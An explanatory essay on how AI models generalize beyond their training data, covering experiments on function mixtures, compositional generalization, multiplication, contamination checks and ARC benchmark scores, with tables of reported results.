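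### Mixtures of functions

Nobody can inspect 200 million web pictures, so removing examples from a web-scale dataset always leaves some doubt about what remains. Researchers can avoid this doubt in small experiments with artificial data, because they generate every training example themselves and can leave a region out from the start.

*Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) applies this approach to in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Each prompt contained pairs (x, f(x)) from one unknown function, and the model had to predict f at a new x. The transformer had 9.5 million parameters and trained on about a billion prompts.

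When the training functions came from two families, the model learned to recognize which family a prompt came from, with almost no loss of accuracy. In one such pair, both families were linear functions of 20 variables, but all the variables mattered in one family and only two mattered in the other. A model trained on both families did about as well on each as a model trained on that family alone. A model trained on only one family did badly on the other, even though both are linear.

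Yadlowsky and colleagues then trained a model on straight lines and sine waves, and tested it on weighted averages of the two, such as half of a line plus half of a wave. The predictions were reasonable when one part dominated, but when both contributed substantially, the predictions were erratic and didn't fit even the examples in the prompt.

This failure is evidence against using the hull test to predict competence. If we treat each function as a point whose coordinates are its values at a long list of inputs, the average of a line and a wave is halfway between two training points, so it is inside the convex hull of the training functions. The model therefore failed while interpolating in the hull sense. Closeness to the training functions is a better predictor, because the average is far from every line and every wave.

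In another test, the waves had an average frequency of 1, and at most about 100 of the billion training prompts had frequencies below 0.01 or above 5. The model handled uncommon frequencies but failed on those so rare that training had included hardly any.

### The task-diversity threshold

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) also studies transformers trained on linear functions, but reports the opposite result, success outside the hull. Each task is a vector w of ten weights, and each answer is the weighted sum of ten inputs, y = w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀x₁₀. The prompt gives up to 50 examples from which the model can work out the weights. All the weight vectors have length 1, so the tasks lie on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions.

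Goddard and colleagues trained a model only on tasks within an angle φ of one fixed direction, which they called the pole, and tested it on tasks from all over the sphere. When φ was well below 120°, the model did well on new tasks inside the trained region and worse outside it. When φ was above about 120°, it did about equally well everywhere, even on tasks almost opposite the pole.

Suppose the pole is the task y = x₁, so that w₁ is 1 and the other weights are 0. The cosine of 120° is −0.5, so the training tasks up to that angle have values of w₁ between −0.5 and 1. No weighted average of these tasks can have a w₁ below −0.5. The hardest test tasks have a w₁ close to −1, so they are outside the hull, but the model still got them right.

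This success still required broad coverage. In ten dimensions, the region within 120° of the pole contains about 94% of the sphere's surface, so the model only had to generalize to the remaining 6%. A model trained up to 90°, which covers half of the sphere, did not generalize fully to the other half. But the threshold stayed at about 120° in three dimensions, where that region covers only 75% of the surface, so the angle seems to matter more than the share covered.

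The model also needs enough distinct tasks. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models, each on between 4 and 2,048 tasks drawn from regions of different widths. With too few tasks, a model learned only the ones it had seen. With many tasks from a narrow region, it could also solve new tasks from that region. It could solve tasks from any region only when the training tasks were many and widely spread.

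A likely reason is that one general method, ordinary least squares, solves every task on the sphere. This standard way to fit a linear relation recovers all ten weights from ten noiseless examples, whatever direction the weight vector points in. Models trained on wide regions performed about as well as least squares. Models trained on narrow regions did better than least squares when the prompt contained only a few examples, because training had given them an inductive bias toward weights from the trained region. The same bias makes them fail outside that region.

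The average of a line and a wave, by contrast, requires a method the model never needed during training. Goddard and colleagues likewise suggest that success depends on the kind of shift as well as on diversity. They cite work by Hill, Eyre and Creager in which transformers failed on test tasks at right angles to all the training tasks. In Ord's terms, this is hyperpolation, because the training data never varied in the directions being tested. Reaching the tasks opposite the pole is only extrapolation, because weighted combinations of tasks from the trained region can produce any task on the sphere if negative weights are allowed.

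The 120° threshold is specific to this problem. It rose to about 135° when the examples contained noise, and ranged from 60° to 135° for small nonlinear functions, depending on how the researchers sampled them. Two legal questions have no obvious equivalent of an angle between them, so the threshold can't be applied directly to a language model. The result does show that adding varied tasks may have little effect on distant inputs until the variety passes some level, so someone running a small trial could wrongly conclude that more data won't help.

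### Programs at a known distance

Writing programs is closer to what people use foundation models for. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) generated about 7 million short arithmetic programs, each with at most six operations such as addition, division, sine and logarithm. They gave small transformers 1,000 input–output pairs from a hidden program and asked for a program that reproduces them. They trained each model on a million programs.

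They measured distance in two ways. Two programs are close in behaviour if their output curves have similar shapes, and close in structure if they combine their operations in similar ways. For example, log(exp(x)) behaves exactly like x but has a different structure. For each measure, they trained a model on programs from the 80% nearest the centre of the space and tested it on new programs from the same region and from the outer 20%. The table gives the share of problems solved on the first attempt.

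| What is new about the outer programs | Inside the trained region | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Structure | 18.8% | 13.0% |

The success rate did not drop for new behaviour, but it fell by almost a third for new structures. A tester who measured novelty only by the shape of the curves would have predicted failures in the wrong place. Larger models did better in every case, but the gap for new structures widened.

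Under a shift in the training data, the problems the models solved were on average closer to the nearest training program than those they failed. When Voigt and colleagues instead trained and tested on programs chosen for variety in behaviour and structure, all the test problems were close to the training data, and the solved problems were about as close as the failed ones. Distance no longer helps predict failures once coverage is dense. Over 80% of first attempts still failed in this second setting, and more programs of the same kind might not fix those failures.

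Voigt and colleagues describe this as "fuzzy behavioral retrieval", but the distances can't establish that. They did not compare the same test programs with and without nearby training data. Programs with unusual structures may be longer or harder to identify from their outputs, which would make them difficult even for a model trained on similar ones. To check this, they could train a second model on an equal number of programs from the whole space and test it on the same outer programs. If it also solved 13%, the gap would come from difficulty. If it solved 19%, the gap would come from missing coverage.

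### How a deletion experiment can mislead

A small drop in performance after deletion may only mean that the similarity measure missed the examples that mattered. In the 2023 CLIP experiment, the measure compared whole pictures, so pictures of different objects in the same style could count as dissimilar. The problem is probably worse for text. Deleting text that resembles questions about slopes, for example, would leave the explanations of the method that Ruis, Mozes and colleagues found to be influential. Researchers can check their measure by having people search the remaining data for useful examples. The 2024 style classifier was in effect such a check on the 2023 data.

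Conversely, a large drop in accuracy can overstate the importance of closeness to the test, because the deleted examples may have been useful for other reasons. Deleting an equal number of random examples controls for the amount of data but hardly reduces its variety. A better control would delete an equally distinctive group that is far from the test, such as all satellite images when the test uses sketches. If accuracy on sketches fell as much without the satellite images, closeness to the test would not explain the drop.

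It is also uncertain how far results from small models apply to the largest ones. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect theirs to hold at larger scales, because the relative loss barely changed as the training set grew fourteenfold. But their largest purged set had 57 million pairs, and even LAION-400M is seven times that size. Goddard and colleagues found the same threshold in models with two, three and ten layers, which is a narrow range. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to repeat part of their work with numbers turned into tokens, as in a language model, but could not get the model to train properly.

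Even the CLIP models took several days each to train on up to eight processors, so a hospital or bank can't rerun the pretraining of a current foundation model to test one kind of input. It can easily remove examples from the data it uses to adapt the model, but this won't remove what the model learned from similar examples in pretraining. If accuracy on rare tumours stays high after the hospital removes examples of them from its own data, the model may have generalized, or it may have seen such tumours in pretraining.

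## Testing new combinations of familiar parts

An input can be new even though every part of it is common in the training data. Suppose a hospital describes each patient by ten attributes, such as age band, diagnosis and main drug, and each attribute has twenty possible values. If the values are equally common, each one appears about 200 times in 4,000 records. But there are 20^10, or about 10^13, possible combinations, and a billion records contain at most one in ten thousand of them. Researchers use the term "compositional generalization" for success on new combinations of parts that each appeared in training.

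Neither account gives a clear prediction for these inputs. If each value has its own variable, set to 1 if the patient has that value and 0 otherwise, every combination is a corner of a hypercube, so the hull test labels every unseen combination as extrapolation. The coverage account gives opposite answers for the individual values and for their combinations, because the data include every value but almost none of the possible combinations. With a billion records spread evenly over the combinations, the record most similar to a new patient will usually differ in two of the ten attributes, which may be close enough unless one of the two is a drug allergy.

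A model can need far less data if it learns the effect of each part separately than if it learns every combination. Suppose a patient's risk is the sum of contributions from ten attributes, each with 20 possible values. A model that learns the contributions separately needs only 191 error-free records, one for a reference patient and, for each attribute, 19 for patients who differ from the reference only in that attribute. A model that learns a separate answer for every combination needs about 10^13 records. If any two attributes can also interact, there are about 16,000 independent quantities to learn. That requires far more than 191 records, but a large hospital could still collect enough.

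According to *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024), the networks it analyses must train on at least as many distinct examples as the rank of the full dataset to generalize to the rest of it. The rank is the size of the largest set of examples in which none is a weighted sum of the others. Eight objects described only by three yes-or-no features, coded as +1 and −1, have rank 3, so three examples can be enough. If each object also has its own label, the rank is 8, and three examples can't be enough even though the objects still share the same features.

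According to *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), the number of examples an ordinary network needs tends to grow with the number of dimensions that matter to the task. On controlled benchmarks, a network built from separate modules can learn from a constant number of examples if the modules match the parts of the task. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025), ordinary transformers had to chain two or three steps, and doubling the number of distinct tokens multiplied the training data they needed by between 4.4 and 6.1. The growth rate was about the same for models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

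### When success can be proved

Predicting the result of a new combination requires knowing the rule that combines the parts as well as the parts themselves. Suppose a courier charges £5 for a small parcel within the city, £9 for a large one within the city and £12 for a small one going abroad. These prices fit a rule that adds a size charge to a destination charge, but they also fit a rule that multiplies the two. A large parcel going abroad would cost 9 + 12 − 5 = £16 if the charges are added and 9 × 12 / 5 = £21.60 if they are multiplied.

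Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, prove that a model will be right on every combination if it fits the training data exactly and three main conditions hold. The model must use the true rule for combining parts, the training data must include every value of every part, and each part must appear in enough different contexts to reveal it fully. The last condition matters when parts can hide one another. If one shape overlaps another in a picture, for example, the training data must show the front shape in different places, so that every pixel of the rear shape is visible at least once.

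The theorem was tested on pictures of two shapes that varied in position, size, colour and form. The networks received these settings as numbers and had to draw the picture. One network drew the whole picture at once. The other, with about as many parameters in total, drew each shape separately and then overlaid them by a fixed rule. Each network was trained on 100,000 pictures. A score of 1 in the table means a perfect drawing, and 0 is what a network would get by always drawing the average picture.

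| Training pictures | Network | Score on similar pictures | Score on all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | Whole picture | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| One shape varies while the other stays in a fixed setting | Whole picture | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| One shape varies while the other stays in a fixed setting | Separate shapes | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| The same, with a range of positions missing | Separate shapes | 0.954 | 0.895 |

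The difference between the second and third rows does not appear in scores on pictures like those in training. The last row shows that an average can hide a failure. The score on all combinations fell only from 0.951 to 0.895, but the errors were concentrated at the missing positions. When part of the rear shape was always hidden in training, the score fell to 0.589.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since one version of the network that violated the third condition scored 0.979. The larger limitation is that someone must know the rule for combining the parts and build it into the network. Wiedemer and colleagues consider this realistic for objects in a scene or instruments in a piece of music, but not for language, where a model has to learn the rule.

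*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) shows how much a model can learn about the rule from data that vary one factor at a time, such as when predicting the effect of two drugs together from trials of each drug alone. Suppose the response is exp(dose A + dose B + s), where s is the patient's sensitivity and no dose exceeds 1. The total dose is at most 1 in single-drug trials but reaches 2 when a patient takes full doses of both drugs. However, a patient with s = 1 who takes one full dose has the same response as a patient with s = 0 who takes both. If s is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the exponent is 2 or more for about one in six patients on a single full dose, so the trials already contain information about that part of the curve. The method uses this information by matching the whole distribution of responses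 at each dose, whereas ordinary regression matches only the average.

This works only if the random variation enters before the curve. Measurement error added to the response afterwards doesn't provide the same information. The proof also requires the interaction part of the response to move in one direction as s rises, and each interaction to depend on a weighted sum of the doses. It covers only combinations in which each dose is within the range tested for that drug alone. Šola and colleagues report success on synthetic data, drug combinations and the tuning of machine learning systems. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell from one-at-a-time data whether the model includes the right number of interactions.

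### Learning the rule from many tasks

A foundation model has no built-in rule for combining concepts, so it has to learn one in training. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) tested whether standard networks can do this. The researchers defined each task by a small network, which they made by mixing a few tables of weights, called modules, from a fixed set. Choosing 3 modules out of 16, for example, gives 560 combinations, before counting the different proportions in which they can be mixed. A larger network received an input and a description of the task, and had to return the small network's output for that input. The researchers held out between 12.5% and 99.9% of the tasks from training and tested the larger network on those.

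Performance on the held-out tasks improved with the number of training tasks and, given enough data, with network size. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. With 16 modules and up to three per task, networks scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on the held-out tasks, whether the tasks were described by a list of modules, a sentence or a set of worked examples.

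If the larger networks had simply memorized the training tasks, they would have scored poorly on held-out ones. Redhardt and colleagues prove that the number of neurons a network needs to handle every combination to a given accuracy grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Going from 16 modules to 32 roughly doubles that requirement, while the number of three-module sets rises from 560 to 4,960. The proof shows that such a network exists, but the evidence that training finds it comes only from experiments on artificial tasks.

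The training tasks must include every module and connect the modules to one another. Suppose a car maker's records list total prices for engines A and B only with bodies C and D, and for engines E and F only with bodies G and H. Adding £1,000 to the estimated prices of A and B, and subtracting it from those of C and D, leaves every recorded total unchanged but raises the predicted price of engine A in body G by £1,000. A single record of A with G would resolve this ambiguity, but no number of additional records of A with C would.

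Other experiments also find that the variety of training data matters more than the amount. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the two separately for image models. Success on new combinations depended on how many different combinations the training data contained, and not on the number of pictures alone. Widely used pretrained models, including CLIP, did better than chance in the paper's tests but were far from perfect. Earlier, *-CFQ* (2020) found that more data kept reducing errors on new combinations, but the problem remained difficult at every dataset size tried. That experiment used models that predate large language models.

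### Objects that never appeared together

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, looked for new combinations in ordinary photographs. They applied the counting method of Udandarao and colleagues to 945 nouns and to CLIP models trained on five collections. For each collection, they kept the test photographs and captions whose objects had each appeared in training but never all in the same training example. They then tested whether CLIP ranked the right photograph for a caption, or the right caption for a photograph, among its first ten choices.

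CLIP found photographs about as well for new combinations as for familiar ones. It was slightly worse at finding captions for the new ones, though still good. Success on a new combination rose steadily with the geometric mean of how often its objects had appeared separately, which for two objects is the square root of the product of their counts. An object with a million examples and one with 100 have a geometric mean of 10,000, the same as two objects with 10,000 examples each. Adding 100 examples of the rare object raises the mean as much as adding a million of the common one, so collecting more of the rarest object improves such a combination with the fewest new examples.

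This is good evidence that CLIP does not need to have seen two objects together to recognize both. However, the test requires little more than that. A system could pass by finding pictures with a dog and keeping those that also had a piano, even if it could not distinguish a dog on a piano from a dog under one. Wiedemer and colleagues make no claim about such relations, or about which object has which colour.

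Their definition of "new" is also broad. A combination of three or more objects counts as new if the full set never appeared together in training, even if every pair did. In the caption-finding test, between 89% and 98% of the photographs counted as new, largely because photographs contain background objects that captions leave out. The image tagger also misses some objects, so a few of the "new" combinations may have been in the training data.

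The study of word co-occurrence described earlier found a very strong correlation between CLIP's accuracy on a pair of concepts and how strongly the two are associated in the training captions. This seems to conflict with the previous finding, but both can be right, because a correlation measures how consistently accuracy rises, not by how much. Before relying on CLIP for an unusual pair of objects, a tester should count how often each object appears in the training captions and then try some pictures of the pair.

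### When a prompt breaks one of the rules

The familiar parts can also be rules. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model trained only on sequences that obey two rules will still follow one when the prompt breaks the other. In one artificial language, each sequence has equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's come before the b's. The prompt "bbaab" breaks the rule about order, so no prompt like it appears in training, but a model can still make the numbers equal by adding one more "a".

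Mészáros and colleagues tried five network designs on six languages. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, did best on the four languages with more complex grammars. They did badly on the two simplest, which require an even number of a's. In one of these, every sequence must also start with "b". When prompts broke this rule by starting with "a", an LSTM (an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates a running memory) still produced an even number of a's 86% of the time, compared with 45% for the transformer and 50% by chance.

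The two models had almost the same loss on ordinary test data, 0.276 and 0.277, so the standard measure of how well a model predicts text would have shown almost no difference between them. The transformer also scored below chance on prompts that broke no rule, which shows that it had not learned to count in twos. Its results varied widely between training runs. A tester who saw only its failures on unfamiliar prompts could easily have concluded that it failed because the prompts were unfamiliar.

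### Longer chains of steps

Arithmetic combines a few familiar operations into chains of any length. To find 7 × 49, a person multiplies 7 by 9, writes 3 and carries 6, then multiplies 7 by 4 and adds the 6, which gives 343. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models learn such procedures, using multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimization problem. Among the models they tested, all now outdated, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right without extra training.

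The more informative experiment controlled the training data. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications that needed at most nine digit-by-digit products, the number needed to multiply two three-digit numbers. The model was almost perfect on new problems of those sizes, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Training it on the written-out steps did not help with larger problems, nor did continuing to train it long after its accuracy had levelled off.

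Dziri and colleagues argue that errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete ten steps without error 90% of the time but a hundred steps only 37% of the time. This can explain a gradual decline, but not a collapse at the edge of the training range. Multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25 single-digit products, about 2.8 times the nine needed for two three-digit numbers. A model that gets 99% of the three-digit problems right should therefore still get about 97% of the five-digit ones, because 0.99^2.8 is 0.97. The collapse on larger problems must come from errors in the steps themselves or in how the model combined them. Dziri and colleagues found that the models could memorize single operations but failed to put them together correctly.

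Some wrong answers contained correct digits. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so 347 × 268 must end in 6 because 7 × 8 is 56. Models learned such shortcuts without carrying out the whole calculation. Someone who checks only a few digits of each answer would overestimate how well the model multiplies.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch for *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. The models had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters and learned two operations on short strings of letters. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Each task applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before its answer. The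 table shows how often the intermediate string and the answer were each exactly right.

| Trained on | Tested on | Intermediate string right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| Shift–rotate | Rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

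In the last two rows, the models reached the right answer without following the instructions. Rotating and shifting give the same result in either order, so a model that always rotates first writes an incorrect intermediate string but still ends with the correct one.

Zhao and colleagues also changed the length and format of the problems. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to produce four. Models also failed on problems with a different number of steps from those in training. Inserting an unknown symbol into a question hurt performance more than deleting or replacing one, and changes to the letters or the names of the operations did more harm than changes elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is a "brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution.

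### Why these failures may not carry over to large models

Zhao and colleagues' test of new combinations had only four possible tasks, and the models trained on at most three. In the second row of the table, every training problem that began with "rotate" continued with "shift". The data were consistent with the rule "after rotating, always shift", and the models' errors fit that rule. Marcus's even numbers have the same ambiguity. Redhardt and colleagues used hundreds of tasks, so far fewer such rules fit the data, and their networks succeeded. The two experiments don't contradict each other. A language model's pretraining is more like Redhardt's experiment, because it contains each common operation in a great many contexts.

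The models also learned the missing combination quickly when Zhao and colleagues made it about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. A model learning the task from scratch would presumably have needed much more.

They also give a bound on the error, but it doesn't predict failure on new combinations. Under this bound, the average error in use is at most the training error, plus 2B times the distance between the distributions of inputs in training and in use, plus a small term for sample size. Here B is the largest possible error on one example, and the distance is the most that the probability of any set of inputs differs between the two distributions. For a combination that never appears in training, the distance is 1, so the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error. A model that was always right would also satisfy the bound, and CLIP was often right about new pairs of objects.

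Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on their letter problems and saw similar trends. But fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can itself teach a model to treat every problem like those examples. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial problems may not capture the variety of natural language, and that nobody outside the companies that build commercial models can measure how far a question is from those models' pretraining data.

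Theory doesn't settle the question for large models either. Quanta Magazine describes a proof that a single-layer transformer can't solve certain combination tasks if it has too few parameters for the number of possible questions. Current models have dozens of layers, and Peng, one of the researchers, said the proof is hard to extend to them. We therefore need to test a large model to learn whether it can multiply longer numbers or follow a new sequence of instructions, and tests of commercial models on altered tasks do this more directly.

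### A puzzle solver that fails on solved puzzles

Aatish Bhatia's puzzle-solving model shows how misleading a test on typical combinations can be. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a GPT, the kind of network used in ChatGPT, to solve the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The model started with no knowledge of any language and was trained on a million random boards, each written as a list of 16 symbols followed by the moves a solving program made.

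The puzzle has about 10^13 possible boards, as many as the hospital has kinds of patient, so the training data contained about one in ten million of them. Bhatia tested the model on 3,000 new random boards, so it could not have memorized the answers. It made the same moves as the solving program on 2,996 boards, solved two with different moves, and failed on the other two.

He then gave the model a board one move from the solution. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. Given a board that was already solved, it made some moves instead of stopping, and lost again. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so checking for low confidence would not have caught them.

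Counting how often each part appeared in training would not have predicted this result. There are 256 ways to put one of the 16 symbols in one of the 16 places, and each occurs in about 62,500 of a million random boards. Every part of the solved board was therefore familiar, which puts the board inside the training space by Marcus's rule. The final move was familiar too, since every training solution ends with one. But the model now had to make that move first, whereas in training it almost always came after dozens of others.

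The number of moves between a board and the solution, a property of the whole board, does predict the failure. Most random boards are at least 30 moves away, and only about one in three million is within 20. A training set of a million boards would have about a one in three chance of containing such a board, and a test set of 3,000 would have about a one in a thousand chance. When Bhatia sorted the test boards by this number, the model was almost perfect at distances where training boards were plentiful, but its accuracy fell sharply on the easy boards, those close to the solution.

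## Judging novelty when the training data are secret

Bhatia could explain his puzzle solver's failures because he had generated every training board himself. Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can do this for their leading models, because the companies keep their training data secret. Outsiders can't count how often a task appears in the data or retrain the model without it. They can only choose test questions that are unlikely to be in the training data, and then judge how unlikely that was.

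### Familiar tasks with a rule changed

Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took tasks that language models did well and changed one rule in each. One altered task was addition in base nine, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries at nine instead of ten. In base ten, 27 + 62 is 89. In base nine, 7 + 2 makes nine, so the last digit is 0 with 1 to carry, and 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, so the answer is 100. Someone who understands carrying needs to change only one number in the procedure. GPT-4 and the other models, all now long outdated, did much worse on most of the altered tasks but usually better than chance. They had apparently learned something general along with habits that fit only the usual version.

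How much an altered task reveals depends on which parts of it stay the same. In the 2024 interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Patel asked Chollet about a question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which models already scored about 95%. In a class of 30 students, a fifth are 12 years old, a third are 13 and a tenth are 11. How many are none of these ages? The answer is 30 − 6 − 10 − 3 = 11. Chollet called GSM8K a memorization benchmark because a model can store a template for this type of problem, insert the numbers and run it. In his stronger sense of the word, reasoning means building a new template on the spot from pieces of old ones.

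Changing the class size from 30 to 60 would therefore catch only a model that had stored the answer 11. To catch a model that has stored the template, a tester must change the problem's structure, for example by saying that a third of the *remaining* students are 13 and a quarter of the rest are 11. In a class of 30, that means subtracting 6, 8 and 4 students, which leaves 12.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of change in *MATH-Perturb*, using 279 hard competition problems. For each problem, they wrote one version that the original method still solves and one that it doesn't. On the versions that needed a different method, accuracy fell by about 16% for OpenAI's o1-mini and 13% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and some models applied the original method anyway.

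A drop like this can also mean that the altered problem is harder. Most people add more slowly in base nine too, so the model's drop needs to be compared with that of people who have plenty of time. A good score is also ambiguous, because developers can train on altered versions once a test of this kind becomes well known. Results on slightly altered tasks are also weak evidence of how a model will do on new kinds of tasks. Chollet told Patel that a language model fine-tuned on some of his puzzles could easily solve slight variations of them, at a time when such models still failed on new puzzles.

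### Questions newer than the training data

Contamination is the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in the training data. One way to avoid it is to use questions written after a model's training ended. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch page for the company's flagship model, reports a check of this kind. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old vulnerabilities might have affected these results, so it built a second version from vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that version and Sol scored 5.5%.

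The newer vulnerabilities may simply be harder to exploit, so we can't conclude that 61 of Astra's 100 points came from memory. Testing an older model, trained before either set of vulnerabilities became public, could help tell which explanation is right. If it scored 40% on the old set and 15% on the new one, the new set would be harder for a model that had seen neither. If it scored 15% on both, familiarity would be the more likely cause of Astra's drop. OpenAI gives no figures for such a model.

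Still, Astra exploited more than a third of a set of vulnerabilities, few if any of which could have been in its training data, and it found and used two that nobody had reported. A company forecasting Astra's performance on next month's vulnerabilities should start from 39%, not 100%. But a recent question can still be of a familiar kind. A vulnerability from August 2026, for example, may come from a mistake that programmers have been making for decades.

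### Questions the developer has not seen

Testers can also keep their questions secret. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI funded the set and has access to 28 of the 48 problems used for testing, along with their solutions. Epoch holds back the other 20. If a model had learned from the 28 problems, it should do better on them than on the other 20.

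Astra later scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set, which means it missed only about one problem. Unless the correction removed most of the held-back problems, Astra must have solved nearly all of them, so OpenAI's access to the rest of the set can't explain much of the score.

Keeping test questions secret doesn't prevent a developer from training a model on similar ones. A developer who has seen a few published samples can pay experts to write thousands of similar problems, or generate them with a program. Training on these is legitimate and increases coverage. The private test set then measures how well the model handles new examples of a type it was trained on, so the score is a good predictor of performance on that type of question but a poor predictor of performance on anything else.

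### What an ARC puzzle asks

ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus that Chollet introduced in 2019, shows how hard it is to tell practice from adaptation. Each puzzle contains a few pairs of small coloured grids, and each pair has an input and an output. The solver has to work out the rule that turns inputs into outputs and apply it to a new input. In a very easy puzzle, the first input might have one blue square in the top row, and its output would have the whole top row in blue. The second pair does the same with a red square in the bottom row. If the new input has a green square in the middle row, the solver should colour the whole row green.

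Every puzzle has its own rule, but the rules draw only on what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object. He told Patel that average people scored about 85%, and that a five-year-old could get more than half right.

Chollet said that to change his mind about language models, he would need to see "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the spot to a task that was truly novel relative to its training data. He said in advance that he would not count a high score from a model trained on millions or billions of puzzles like ARC's, because the model might score well through overlap between those puzzles and the test, which he regarded as memorization. Applying his standard therefore requires knowing what a model trained on.

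Jack Cole's system, which had only 240 million parameters, had already scored 35% by combining practice and adaptation. Cole pretrained it on millions of generated ARC-style puzzles, then fine-tuned it on the spot for each test puzzle. Chollet said it scored only 1% or 2% without the on-the-spot tuning, so practice alone did little for a model of this size. But he gave no figure for on-the-spot tuning without the practice puzzles, so the result doesn't show how much of the 35% depended on them.

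Patel asked why, if a model's training covers everything people want done, it should matter whether the model can handle anything else. Chollet replied that no training set can cover everything, because the space of possible tasks is infinite and the world changes every day. Patel has a point when it comes to a bank whose forms stay the same for years, but the bank needs a model that can adapt when the forms change.

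### From near zero to near perfect

ARC now has three generations. The original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* explains that ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, tests whether a solver can combine familiar concepts in new ways. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces the third generation, in which the solver plays small turn-based games without instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Scores also depend on how many actions the solver needs compared with people.

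| Test | Earlier score | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% |

The first figure comes from a statement by Chollet, reproduced in Willison (2024). The same statement reports that o3 had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, after training on that test's public puzzles. The 3.0% is from the ARC-AGI-2 paper by Chollet and colleagues, while The Decoder put o3 at 1–2%. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) gives the starting score for ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI itself reported Astra's scores on the first two tests. It also lists four other models, one of its own and three from Anthropic, that scored between 89% and 93% on ARC-AGI-2, so the gain on that test is not unique to Astra.

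No later ARC-AGI-3 score seems to have appeared. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and none of the launch charts Zvi lists in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* is for ARC.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose abruptly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By the end of July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 about 30%.

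Any such score depends partly on the harness, the software that passes a model its inputs, stores its notes and carries out its moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, compares two harnesses on the same semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. ARC Prize ran both at each of Astra's reasoning-effort settings.

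| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

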